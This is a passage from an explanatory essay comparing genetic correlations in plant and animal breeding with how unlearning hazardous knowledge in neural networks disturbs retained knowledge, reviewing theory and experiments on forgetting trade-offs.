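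An experiment on developing wings supports this. Piercing a wing at the right stage produces an extra eyespot where there is normally none. These extra eyespots were blacker in the lines selected for black and golder in the lines selected for gold, even though nobody had selected on that part of the wing. If the threshold is shared, colour differences between the eyespots of one butterfly may be developmental accidents that its offspring don't inherit. The true genetic correlation would then be close to 1, about two standard errors above the estimate of 0.68.

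The difference between size and colour could have other explanations. Past natural selection may have correlated eyespot sizes through linkage disequilibrium, which breaks down quickly, or the starting stock may by chance have contained useful rare variants for size but not for colour. The two experiments also used different wings, but this probably matters less, because selection on forewing eyespot size also separated the sizes of the two hindwing eyespots whose colours selection did not separate.

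| Traits | Genetic correlation | Generations | Result of selection against the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radish filament and tube length | 0.85 | 8 and 9 | Lines 3.4 and 5.8 standard deviations apart |
| Butterfly eyespot colour | 0.68 | 10 | Almost no separation |
| Butterfly eyespot size | 0.58 | 10 | Rapid separation, with new combinations |
| Mouse tibia length and body mass | 0.40 and 0.48 | 14 | Tibia 9–13% longer, body mass unchanged |

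Selection separated the traits with the strongest correlation in the table, but not a pair with a weaker one. Selection can separate two traits only if some heritable variation affects one more than the other, and an imprecise correlation is weak evidence about whether such variation exists. Knowing how the traits develop would have helped the butterfly breeders more than a slightly better estimate of the correlation.

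### A fly wing that changed back

Successful selection can also have harmful effects that appear only later. In 2015 Bolstad and colleagues reported an experiment on the relationship between size and shape in the wings of *Drosophila melanogaster*. The slope relating the position of a wing vein to wing size is nearly the same in 111 related species, whose lineages go back at least 50 million years. Within 26 generations, artificial selection pushed this slope to the edge of the range found among those species. When selection stopped, the slope quickly moved back towards its old value.

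The decay of linkage disequilibrium could explain only a small part of the reversal. Natural selection against unusual wings was also an unlikely cause, because other lines in the experiment had even more unusual wings and kept them. Bolstad and colleagues suggest that changing the slope harmed some unknown, unmeasured trait through pleiotropy, so that flies closer to the original slope left more offspring.

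### Mildew-resistant wheat

Breeders have to work with the variation already present in their animals or plants, but gene editing can disable a chosen gene. The fungi that cause powdery mildew in many crops need a plant's *MLO* genes to infect it, and plants without these genes have durable resistance. *CRISPR-Cas9 Editing of Grapevine Clade V-Related MLO Genes* lists calcium signalling and root development among the gene family's other functions. Plants that lose *MLO* often age early, grow less and yield less.

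Bread wheat has three versions of the gene. In 2014 the Beijing laboratory of the plant geneticist Caixia Gao disabled all three and got resistant plants that grew poorly, except for one that grew normally. *Genome-edited powdery mildew resistance in wheat without growth penalties* (2022) explains the exception. That plant had lost about 304,000 letters of DNA at one of the three *MLO* sites. The deletion changed how the nearby DNA was packed, which switched on a neighbouring gene, *TMT3*, in tissues where it is normally inactive. *TMT3* encodes a protein that moves glucose into the cell's main storage compartment. The plant still lacked *MLO*, but the activity of *TMT3* made up for the damage to its growth.

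Activating *TMT3* also restored growth when *MLO* was missing in *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that geneticists use as a model plant. Nobody fully understands why the extra sugar transport helps, according to CRISPR Medicine News' *Multiplex CRISPR Could be Universal Path for Resistance to Major Plant Disease*. Gao's group needed nearly eight years to work out what had happened in the one lucky plant. They then edited about 6,000 embryos to recreate the change in commercial wheat varieties. Thirty-one of the resulting plants had the large deletion, and six of those had also lost both copies of all three *MLO* genes. The same deletion is unlikely to help other crops, because it works only when *TMT3* lies beside *MLO*.

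The evidence that the edited wheat has no drawbacks is encouraging but limited. Farming Portal's *Gene-edited wheat resists dreaded fungus without pesticides* reports that the researchers counted the grain on each of about 30 plants from the field plots and found no statistically significant difference, but a sample that small could miss a modest loss. The edit may also have other drawbacks. *Evidence for Allele-Specific Levels of Enhanced Susceptibility of Wheat mlo Mutants* tested other *MLO* mutants against wheat blast, a different fungal disease, and found that the blast fungus grew more on the mutants with the strongest mildew resistance. A grower who checked only height and yield in a blast-free field would miss this. The blast study didn't include the 2022 line, so it doesn't show whether that line has the same weakness.

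Breeders can also choose a gene with fewer side effects. *CRISPR-mediated genome editing of wheat for enhancing disease resistance* reports that disabling all three wheat versions of the gene *EDR1* gives moderate mildew resistance without a growth penalty. Breeders then don't need a compensating change, but the resistance is weaker.

### How pleiotropy itself can change

The usual models assume that a gene variant's effects are fixed and that selection changes only how common the variant is. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015), in *Constraints Evolve*, argue that the effects depend on the rest of the genome and on the environment. A variant that affects two traits in one population may affect only one of them in another, so selection on other genes can weaken the correlation between the traits.

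In maize, a mutation called *opaque-2* doubles the amount of lysine, an essential nutrient, in the starchy part of the kernel, but it also makes the kernels soft and vulnerable to insects. Breeders found variants of other genes that suppress these side effects and bred them into the high-lysine plants, producing maize with both high lysine and hard kernels. As in the edited wheat, the original mutation stayed in place and a change elsewhere in the genome removed the harm.

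Something similar happens when *Arabidopsis* loses its *MLO* genes. The loss normally makes the leaves age early, but *The role of MLO in powdery mildew susceptibility* found no early ageing in plants that also lacked three other genes, and these plants still resisted mildew. The environment can also matter. Pavličev and Cheverud cite a stickleback gene that affects both armour and body growth in fresh water, but only armour in the sea.

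A few striking genes could be exceptions, so Pavličev and Cheverud also describe genome-wide searches. In mice, Cheverud and colleagues looked for places in the genome where genetic differences alter the relationship between two traits, and found several that affect parts of the lower jaw. Later searches found more for limb lengths and organ sizes. This is good evidence that pleiotropy varies within populations, and selection can change it only if it varies. But a particular pair of traits may have no suitable variant available, or the variant may take a long time to find.

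### Correlations in wild populations

Experimenters can select directly against a genetic correlation for many generations, which natural selection rarely does. To see how much correlations matter in the wild, Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, used more than 12 years of records on each of ten bird populations to estimate the G-matrix for body mass and wing, bill and lower-leg length. They calculated how fast natural selection should improve the birds' reproductive success, first with the estimated correlations and then with all correlations set to zero.

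The correlations reduced the predicted rate of adaptation by 28% on average. About 60% of the genetic variance was in overall body size, while selection mostly favoured changes in other directions. Teplitsky and colleagues predicted the 28% reduction from the G-matrix and did not test it against evolution in the same populations. An earlier review of 45 studies, which they cite, found that correlations could slow or speed up adaptation, and the red deer on Rum showed little constraint.

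Schluter's finding that populations tend to diverge along the line of least resistance also holds for a species of eucalyptus. In *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, Costa e Silva, Potts and Harrison (2020) compared wood from 1,857 trees grown in one Tasmanian trial. The G-matrices of mainland and island trees were broadly similar, and the populations had diverged mainly along a direction with a lot of genetic variation. As with Schluter's sticklebacks, the match could reflect natural selection rather than genetic limits. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) found that the pattern extends to the new variation that mutation supplies, based on measurements of more than 50,000 fly wings.

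Such patterns have lasted for millions of years, yet radish breeders overcame a correlation of 0.85 in nine generations. The fly wings that changed back suggest one explanation for the difference. An experimenter can keep selecting for a new combination of traits despite its hidden disadvantages, but in the wild natural selection acts against those disadvantages in every generation.

A precisely estimated genetic correlation, together with the variances and the strength of selection, therefore predicts reasonably well how fast two traits will separate over the next few generations. A rough estimate, like the one for eyespot colour, is a much poorer guide to whether they can separate at all. The correlation also cannot reveal harm to traits outside the G-matrix, or rule out a change elsewhere in the genome that removes the side effect, like the one Gao's group found by accident.

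## How far the genetic equations carry over to neural networks

One weight in a neural network can influence the answers to many questions, much as a pleiotropic gene influences many traits. Training that changes one answer therefore tends to change others. For a small training step, the equation for these side effects has the same form as Lande's equation, so some of what breeders know about correlated traits also applies to networks. How much applies depends on the size of the steps and on how the network changes as it trains.

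### The neural tangent kernel and the G-matrix

Let $\mathbf{z}$ list a network's outputs on some chosen inputs, and let $\mathbf{J}$ be the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. A small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, changes the outputs by about $\mathbf{J}\,\Delta\theta$. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest, which is $-\eta\,\mathbf{J}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ lists how steeply the error rises with each output and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Putting the two together gives

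$$\Delta\mathbf{z}=\eta\,\mathbf{K}(-\mathbf{r}),\qquad \mathbf{K}=\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^{\mathsf T}$$

Lande's equation, $\Delta\bar{\mathbf{z}}=\mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}$, has the same structure. The selection gradient $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ points towards higher fitness and $-\mathbf{r}$ points towards lower error, and a matrix converts each into actual changes. The network's matrix, $\mathbf{K}$, is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. *What is the neural tangent kernel for?* (2025) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler, who used it to study networks in the limit of infinite width.

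Suppose a network has only two weights. Raising one of them by a unit raises output A by 1 and output B by 0.8, while raising the other leaves A alone and raises B by 0.6. The kernel is then

$$\mathbf{K}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the same as the G-matrix of the breeder who wanted less of $X$ without changing $Y$. The same figures follow: a push of −0.5 on A lowers A by 0.5 and B by 0.4, or A by only 0.18 if an opposing push holds B still.

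The correspondence is exact only if all genes vary equally and independently. To a first approximation, $\mathbf{G}=\mathbf{J}\mathbf{C}\mathbf{J}^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf{J}$ now holds the effect of each gene on each trait and $\mathbf{C}$ holds the variances and covariances of the genes. If genes varied equally and independently, $\mathbf{C}$ would reduce to a constant and $\mathbf{G}$ would have the form of the kernel, but real genes don't vary this way. Training usually departs from the simple form too, because most developers use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately. This rescaling puts another matrix between $\mathbf{J}$ and $\mathbf{J}^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf{C}$ is in the genetic equation.

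*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) draws a similar parallel, starting from biology. It treats Lande's equation as a learning rule that climbs the fitness gradient, with the trait covariances determining how far each step goes in each direction. This interpretation relies on a maximum-entropy assumption about the population.

The equations' shared form is weak evidence that networks and populations behave alike over longer periods. An equation of this form results whenever a small change follows a gradient and passes through a roughly linear map, which happens in many systems over a single step.

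### A table of abilities

The same calculation extends from single outputs to broad abilities. One could choose a test for each ability, such as a set of biology questions and a set of coding problems, and calculate the gradient of the model's error on each test. The dot product of two gradients (found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results) gives how much a small training step on one test changes the error on the other. A table of all the dot products would be a language model's closest equivalent to a G-matrix.

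Nobody appears to have published such a table for a broad set of abilities in a language model. Researchers have measured how much the forget material overlaps with the retain material, but that is only one entry in the table. The breeders' results on weak correlations suggest that the other entries matter too, since ten modest overlaps can constrain a change as tightly as one very strong overlap.

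The closest published analogue is a pair of matrices in *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026), whose rows and columns represent individual training examples rather than abilities. *Retain cross-leverage* measures how strongly a change aimed at each forget example affects the output on each retained example. *Forget self-leverage* measures how distinctive each forget example is relative to the retain set, and how much the forget examples overlap.

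Both matrices depend on how tightly the retained examples constrain the weights. If many retained examples depend on a combination of weights, the leverage through that combination is small. The plain kernel counts all combinations equally.

For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the side effects of unlearning. Take a training set of $n$ examples, one of which the developer wants to remove by gradient ascent with a retain term. Compared with a model trained again without that example, the output on a retained example is off by

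$$\frac{\rho}{n}\cdot\frac{k_{rf}}{1-\rho\,k_{ff}/n}\cdot e$$

where $k_{rf}$ is the cross-leverage between the two examples, $k_{ff}$ is the self-leverage of the forgotten one, $e$ is the retrained model's error on it, and $\rho$ weights forgetting against keeping. The cross-leverage determines how much of the disturbance reaches the retained example, while the denominator determines how large the disturbance becomes. If $\rho\,k_{ff}/n$ is 0.5, the denominator doubles the effect, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. At 1 the formula breaks down, because the incentive to forget has grown as strong as the retained data's hold on the weights.

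A developer can calculate these quantities before unlearning anything. For nonlinear networks, though, the formula is only an approximation that holds near the retrained model. It also doesn't cover representation misdirection, which works on the network's internal activations instead of its output error.

### When a step must damage retained knowledge

Breeders can calculate how much of the response in one trait remains when another has to stay constant. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, prove a similar result for a single unlearning step. Let $\mathbf{g}_f$ be the gradient of the average error on the forget set and $\mathbf{g}_r$ the gradient of the average error on the retain set. The developer wants the step to raise the forget error by at least $Q$, and limits its length to $R$ so that the linear approximation stays accurate. A rise in the retain error is then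 unavoidable exactly when

$$\cos\phi>\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{Q}{R\,\|\mathbf{g}_f\|}\right)^2}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With gradients of length 1, $R=1$ and $Q=0.5$, the threshold is about 0.87.

A training step leaves the retain error unchanged only if it is at right angles to the retain gradient. The more closely the forget and retain gradients align, the less such a step can raise the forget error. If the forget and retain sets are identical, the cosine between the gradients is 1, and any step that raises the forget error also raises the retain error.

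With the same numbers, the retain error must rise by at least 0.07 at a cosine of 0.9, 0.20 at 0.95 and 0.5 at 1. When the cosine is below 0.87, a well-chosen step can raise the forget error by 0.5 without raising the retain error. When it is below −0.5, the developer doesn't need to target forgetting, because a full-length step of ordinary training on the retain set raises the forget error by more than 0.5.

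The cosine, $\cos\phi$, corresponds to the genetic correlation, $r$. Under the theorem, when the cosine is positive, a step that may not raise the retain error can still achieve a fraction $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\phi}$ of its maximum forgetting. The corresponding fraction for a breeder is $1-r^2$ when the traits have equal variances.

| Cosine or genetic correlation | Forgetting left, for a step of fixed length | Response left, for fixed selection on $X$ |
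|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The columns differ because they hold different things constant. In the two-weight network, the push that lowered A by 0.5 moved the weights a distance of 0.5. Adding the opposing push on B shortened the move to 0.3. Chen and colleagues' developer is free to lengthen the protected step back to 0.5, which would lower A by 0.30, or 60% of the unrestricted change, instead of 0.18. A breeder with enough animals to choose from could likewise make up some of the loss by selecting more strictly.

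Whether the damage is unavoidable depends on how much forgetting the developer demands per step. If the developer asked for a rise of 0.1 per step instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 0.995, so only almost perfectly aligned gradients would force any damage. If the gradients never changed, the developer could reach the same total forgetting through many small harmless steps. Breeders are in the same position when a correlation is below 1. But gradients do change from step to step, and Chen and colleagues point out that reconciling the two goals can become harder after several rounds of unlearning the same material.

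The size of the gradients matters as well as the angle. Under plain gradient ascent, the rise in retain error per unit rise in forget error is

$$\frac{\mathbf{g}_r\cdot\mathbf{g}_f}{\|\mathbf{g}_f\|^2}$$

which matches the breeders' ratio of a covariance to a variance. If the cosine is 0.5 and the retain gradient is twice as long as the forget gradient, the two errors rise equally fast. Comparing unlearning runs by cosine alone would miss this, just as the genetic correlation alone doesn't give the size of a correlated response.

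Chen and colleagues' condition protects only the average error on the retain set, which can hide damage to part of the set. Suppose the retain set is half chemistry and half history, and the two halves have gradients of equal length, with cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 respectively to the forget gradient. The average retain gradient is then at right angles to the forget gradient, so by the theorem there is no conflict. Yet a step along the forget gradient would make the model worse at chemistry and better at history. The effects of two pleiotropic genes can cancel in the same way, producing a genetic correlation of zero. The condition also doesn't protect adjacent knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover.

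### Damage near the forgotten example

Gradient ascent doesn't spread its damage evenly. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), the first theoretical result concerns linear regression, where the prediction for an example is a weighted sum of its features. The model has more examples than features, and the developer deletes one example, $x_f$, by taking several steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. Dolgova and Stich compare the result with a model trained again without $x_f$. For a retained example $x_q$, the expected excess in squared error is approximately

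$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on the deleted example and on the number and size of the steps, but not on $x_q$. The approximation improves as the number of examples grows.

The excess error grows with the square of the overlap because gradient ascent on a single example $x_f$ can change the weights only along that example's features. The prediction for $x_q$ therefore shifts in proportion to its overlap with $x_f$, and the squared error grows with the square of that shift. If all examples have the same length, one with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted example has nine times the excess error of one with a cosine of 0.3, and one at right angles to it has almost none.

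Dolgova and Stich illustrate the effect with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They made a trained network forget the digit 9, either by gradient ascent or by training it on random labels for the 9s. With both methods, the digits whose representations were closest to those of the 9s lost the most accuracy compared with a retrained network. This supports the idea that damage also concentrates near the forgotten material in a nonlinear network. But nine remaining digits are too few to confirm that the damage grows with the square of the overlap.

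Training on a retain set may not protect harmless knowledge outside that set. For logistic regression with random labels, Dolgova and Stich prove that adding training on the entire retain set can bring the model back into agreement with the retrained one on every retained example. But this doesn't guarantee agreement on new examples nearby. The model can still get a new example wrong if that example shares features with the forget set that the retained examples don't constrain. For hazardous biology, this would mean that a model could answer correctly on every harmless fact in its retain set and still do worse on related ones.

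The overlap determines where the damage falls, but some of the damage is avoidable. Zhao and colleagues show that in linear regression a single *Newton step*, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, lands exactly on the retrained model, so the excess error from gradient ascent comes entirely from the method. Newton steps require too much computation and are too fragile for large language models. Dolgova and Stich reduced the damage by replacing the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on retained examples near the forget set. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this brought the unlearned network much closer to the retrained one, especially near the forgotten images.

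These results all use retraining without the forget set as the standard, but a developer may want to preserve more than retraining would. Retraining also changes the outputs on retained examples, by an amount that depends on the same cross-leverage. If a model learned some ordinary biology only from virology papers in the forget set, a retrained model would lack it too. Dolgova and Stich wouldn't count that loss as damage, but a biology student using the model would notice it.

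### A population and a single network

A G-matrix describes differences among the members of a population. A breeder chooses which of the existing variants to pass on, without altering any animal. *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model* (2026) notes that a population with no genetic variance in some direction can't respond to selection in that direction. A trained model is a single object with no variants to choose among, and its developer can change any weight by any amount, so in this respect unlearning is more like gene editing than breeding.

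Direct access to the weights gives developers some advantages over breeders. Breeders have to estimate the G-matrix from the records of relatives, and the estimates are often poor. A developer can calculate the gradients for a given set of examples almost exactly, although doing so for every subject a model knows would take a lot of computation. Training also doesn't use up anything comparable to the genetic variation that selection depletes as favourable variants become common.

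A network's billions of weights also allow far more independent changes than any set of traits a breeder measures, and an enormous number of those changes leave a given subject untouched. But a general-purpose model also has an enormous number of things to preserve, and each additional one can only narrow the choice of changes. Suppose a developer wants to protect ten subjects whose gradients are at right angles to each other and each have a cosine of 0.3 with the forget gradient. A step of fixed length that avoids affecting any of them would keep only 32% of its maximum forgetting, compared with 95% if the developer protected just one.

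Recombination gradually breaks up genetic correlations that come from linkage disequilibrium. Ordinary training has no equivalent process because it doesn't reshuffle weights between models, so a network won't lose an accidental overlap between capabilities just because time passes.

The equations also predict changes in error, which don't fully capture what a developer cares about. A model's error on a passage can rise sharply while it still answers questions about the passage. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and applied several unlearning methods until each had the same average error on the forgotten digit. The networks still gave very different outputs and differed substantially from a retrained network. Selection experiments have less of this problem because breeders usually measure the trait of interest directly.

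### Larger steps and a moving kernel

Both equations are accurate for one small change at a time, but for different reasons. The network equation ignores the curvature of the outputs, so it gets worse as the step gets longer. The breeder's equation also relies strongly on the parents' genetic values following a normal distribution, and nobody can observe that distribution directly (Houchmandzadeh, 2013, *Response to Selection for continuous traits*). Houchmandzadeh derives an alternative based on how far the population lags behind the best trait value. If fitness falls off from that value along a normal curve, the alternative is exact for any distribution of parents, and selection doesn't change its coefficients. It may therefore suit long-term studies better than the G-matrix. But neural networks have no population distribution to correct for, so this improvement doesn't help with unlearning.

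For a network, the larger problem is that the kernel changes during training. The kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied. The network then learns only by reweighting features it already has, and the equation describes all of training, not just one step. Real networks also learn new features, which changes $\mathbf{J}$ and therefore the overlap between subjects.

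According to *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, realistic models are usually outside the fixed-kernel regime. Still, the kernel calculated at the end of training can sometimes approximate what the network has learned, although nobody knows in general when it does. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) gives evidence that the main directions of this kernel can reveal the features a network uses. If so, the kernel is a reasonable description of a finished model, but it may not stay accurate while an unlearning method is changing that model.

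How quickly a kernel measured at the start of unlearning goes out of date probably depends on the method. A short, gentle unlearning run moves the weights much less than the original training did, so the kernel may remain useful throughout. Predictions based on it should fail sooner for gradient ascent than for negative preference optimization, which moves the weights much less over many steps in the simple model that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

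The way genes affect traits also evolves, so a moving kernel doesn't by itself distinguish neural networks from organisms. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) simulated populations with 100 genes and 100 traits, in which many combinations of traits were better than their neighbours but few were the best overall. When each gene controlled one trait, all 1,000 attempts got stuck before reaching a best combination. Once selection had shaped a network of genes that regulate one another, all 1,000 attempts succeeded.

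The evolved network worked by creating pleiotropy, which made traits that go well together change together. Kounios and colleagues build on earlier work showing that selection on the links between genes is formally equivalent to a simple learning rule for neural networks. These shared effects help only when the environment has regularities to learn. By the same reasoning, a language model may use shared features for virology and the rest of biology because they helped it predict text about both. Removing that overlap could harm the model's performance more than removing an accidental correlation would.

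### Breeding as a model of training

AI training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because someone directs it. Developers choose the training text and objective, as breeders choose the parents and living conditions of their animals. Unlearning with a retain set resembles a restricted selection index, since the developer tries to remove one capability while explicitly keeping others unchanged.

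The analogy between breeding and training is loose. A breeder must judge whole animals and wait for useful variants to appear, while gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every weight from every batch of text. That should allow finer changes than breeding. It also makes training look more like learning in a brain, although developers can set a model's objective more freely than anyone can set what a brain finds rewarding.

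Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can also change its behaviour on seemingly unrelated subjects, a kind of generalisation that breeders would find strange. Breeding has no equation for predicting how far such a change will spread, so researchers have to test the model to find out.

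## The view that dangerous and useful knowledge cannot be separated

The most pessimistic of the three views holds that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that removing the hazardous part without harming general reasoning is practically impossible. Siddiqui and colleagues, who argue against this view, call it the "Futility of Removal".

Barez and colleagues make the fullest case for a narrower version of this view. They think unlearning is promising for deleting specific data, such as one person's records, but much less so for controlling what a model can do. They argue that a fact is usually localized, while a capability comes from many pieces of information working together, possibly from different fields. They expect removal to get harder as the target moves from particular training examples to general knowledge, then to knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and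 then to abilities that combine several skills. Hazardous biology and cyberattack techniques are near the hard end of this range.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses. This is partly a matter of definition, but how much of a field it applies to is an empirical question.
2. Dangerous facts can follow from harmless facts, and dangerous skills build on general ones. This is empirical.
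3. A model that keeps the harmless parts can put them together again. This is empirical, and the answer may change as models improve.
4. A network stores different abilities in the same weights, so changing one disturbs others. This is empirical, and may vary from model to model.
5. Therefore, removing a dangerous ability for good means removing useful knowledge too.

Better editing tools might overcome the problem of shared weights. They wouldn't solve the other problems, because those would remain even in a model trained from scratch without the dangerous text.

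### The same knowledge in different hands

Unlearning removes a concept for every user, whatever their purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts this with safety training, which teaches a model to respond differently depending on the request. Removal can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them.

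One response is to aim only to prevent harmful uses of a concept. *ConceptGuard* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same concept and tests whether a method prevents the harmful uses while preserving the harmless ones. But a model that passes still has the concept, so the result is closer to refusal than to removal.

If a fact is both dangerous and useful, removing it from a model always loses something useful. The size of the loss depends on how many such facts there are and who needs them. Siddiqui and colleagues think that some detailed guidance, such as how to make a pathogen more lethal, should be off limits in every context. The loss can be small if a developer removes only material of that kind, which would inconvenience a few specialists but leave most biology students unaffected.

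### Facts that follow from other facts

Deleting a fact achieves little if the model can deduce it from what remains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 100 fictitious people, 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birthplaces, birth years and jobs. If a model knows that Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, it can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if the remaining facts no longer imply it. Deeply unlearning a single fact can require removing more than ten others.

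One study tested four unlearning methods on four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, removing one target fact at a time. No method removed at least 80% of the facts it needed to remove while keeping 80% of the others. The best result, from gradient ascent, kept 77%. The damage was concentrated in facts close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

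Most of the loss was logically unnecessary, so these results support the pessimistic view less than they seem to. The 77% excludes the facts that had to be removed to make the target impossible to deduce. Ten such facts would be only 1.4% of the 700, whereas the methods lost more than 20% of the other facts. None of the four methods trained on a retain set, so unnecessarily crude editing is a likely cause of the extra loss.

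Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, ran a similar test on larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. They chose 100 target facts and compared three forget sets. The first contained only the targets, the second added every supporting fact their search had found, and the third added a small selection of those supporting facts, just enough to break each chain of reasoning that led to a target.

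The table gives the results for negative preference optimization with a retain term. The forgetting score runs from 0 (the supporting chains are as strong in the model as before) to 1 (all of them are lost). The last column shows how many answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

| Model | Forget set | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
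| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma | Targets and selected facts | 0.58 | 84% |
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen | Targets and selected facts | 0.88 | 89% |

On Gemma, thorough forgetting severely damaged neighbouring knowledge. Choosing the facts carefully preserved most of that knowledge, but the model then forgot much less. On Qwen, the same approach achieved most of the forgetting with only modest damage. The novels imply the same relationships for both models, so logic alone can't explain the difference.

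The approach weakened as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a hazardous field would involve far more facts than that. Wang and colleagues think the drop may be partly because their search missed more of the supporting chains.

Family relationships are also unusually easy to deduce. Many specialised facts in biology come from experiments, and nobody could work them out from a textbook. The share of dangerous knowledge that follows from harmless knowledge could therefore be much smaller than in these tests, but neither study measured it.

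### Abilities rebuilt from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues worry most about harmful abilities built from harmless knowledge, which they call "an inherent limitation that unlearning cannot fully address".

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example about animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still has the concepts of cats, stripes and bigness, which are all it needs to reason about tigers. Removing those concepts as well would damage its knowledge of zebras. A model that had never encountered a tiger in training would have the same concepts, so the paper concludes that even exact unlearning isn't enough and that developers will also need to filter the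 model's inputs and outputs.

The example shows that a model can in principle rebuild removed knowledge, but the concept of a tiger is only one short step from the model's existing knowledge. A dangerous task may require many steps, some of which depend on specialised details or practical experience. Barez and colleagues mostly say that models may rebuild hazardous abilities, and do not measure how often this happens.

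*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a real example involving copyright. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Those pictures included people's own photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears, so the example is good evidence that developers struggle to find all the relevant data, but weak evidence that models can assemble a missing concept from unrelated parts.

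Bogen and colleagues also explain how removing a broader range of knowledge damages a model. To stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, a developer could remove everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model would also lose the ability to draw many other things.

Hacking ability is a more worrying example. Anthropic did not explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview to hack. The blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This suggests that a developer can produce a dangerous ability just by making a model better at ordinary programming. But it doesn't show that a model would develop the same ability if it had never read about computer security.

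Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal can be worthwhile even if a determined expert could undo it, because it hinders the many attackers with limited time and money. This is a good reason to attempt removal, but it becomes weaker as models improve, because a model that reasons better can rebuild more of the removed knowledge for an attacker who knows little.

### Skills learned only after other skills

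Skills can depend on one another even when no fact implies another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with an artificial task for small neural networks. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, in which four digits are switches and 64 are data. Each switch has its own group of four data digits. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 digits together. The network has to learn which digits belong to which group.

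The combined task is easy for a network that has learned the simple ones, because it only needs to combine four answers. For example, if three of the groups contain an odd number of ones and the fourth contains an even number, the total must be odd. A network that hasn't learned the simple tasks has to find the right 16 digits among 64 all at once. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

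Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple and combined tasks together, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined task alone learned it, so a network needed broader training to acquire this narrow skill.

The same may be true of some dangerous skills, which would explain why general models are often the best at specialised work. Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is contrived and that many narrow systems don't need such breadth. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

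Even where skills do depend on one another in this way, the simple tasks don't depend on the combined one. Removing general biology would probably take advanced virology with it, but removing advanced virology need not damage general biology. The pessimistic view therefore also depends on the claim that a model can easily rebuild the advanced skill. In this experiment, having the foundations made the combined task learnable, but 13 of the 40 networks still never learned it in the time available, despite training on both the task and its components.

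### Skills spread across many neurons

Removing a skill would be easy if it had its own neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested whether skills are separated this way by training networks on two combined tasks that used different digits and shared no simple tasks. They then tried to keep one combined task and remove the other by *pruning*, or deleting the neurons that matter least for the task they wanted to keep.

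The two tasks were often entangled. Even after as much pruning as possible without losing the wanted task, the network often kept part of the unwanted one. The amount varied a lot with the random seed used in training, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted task completely.

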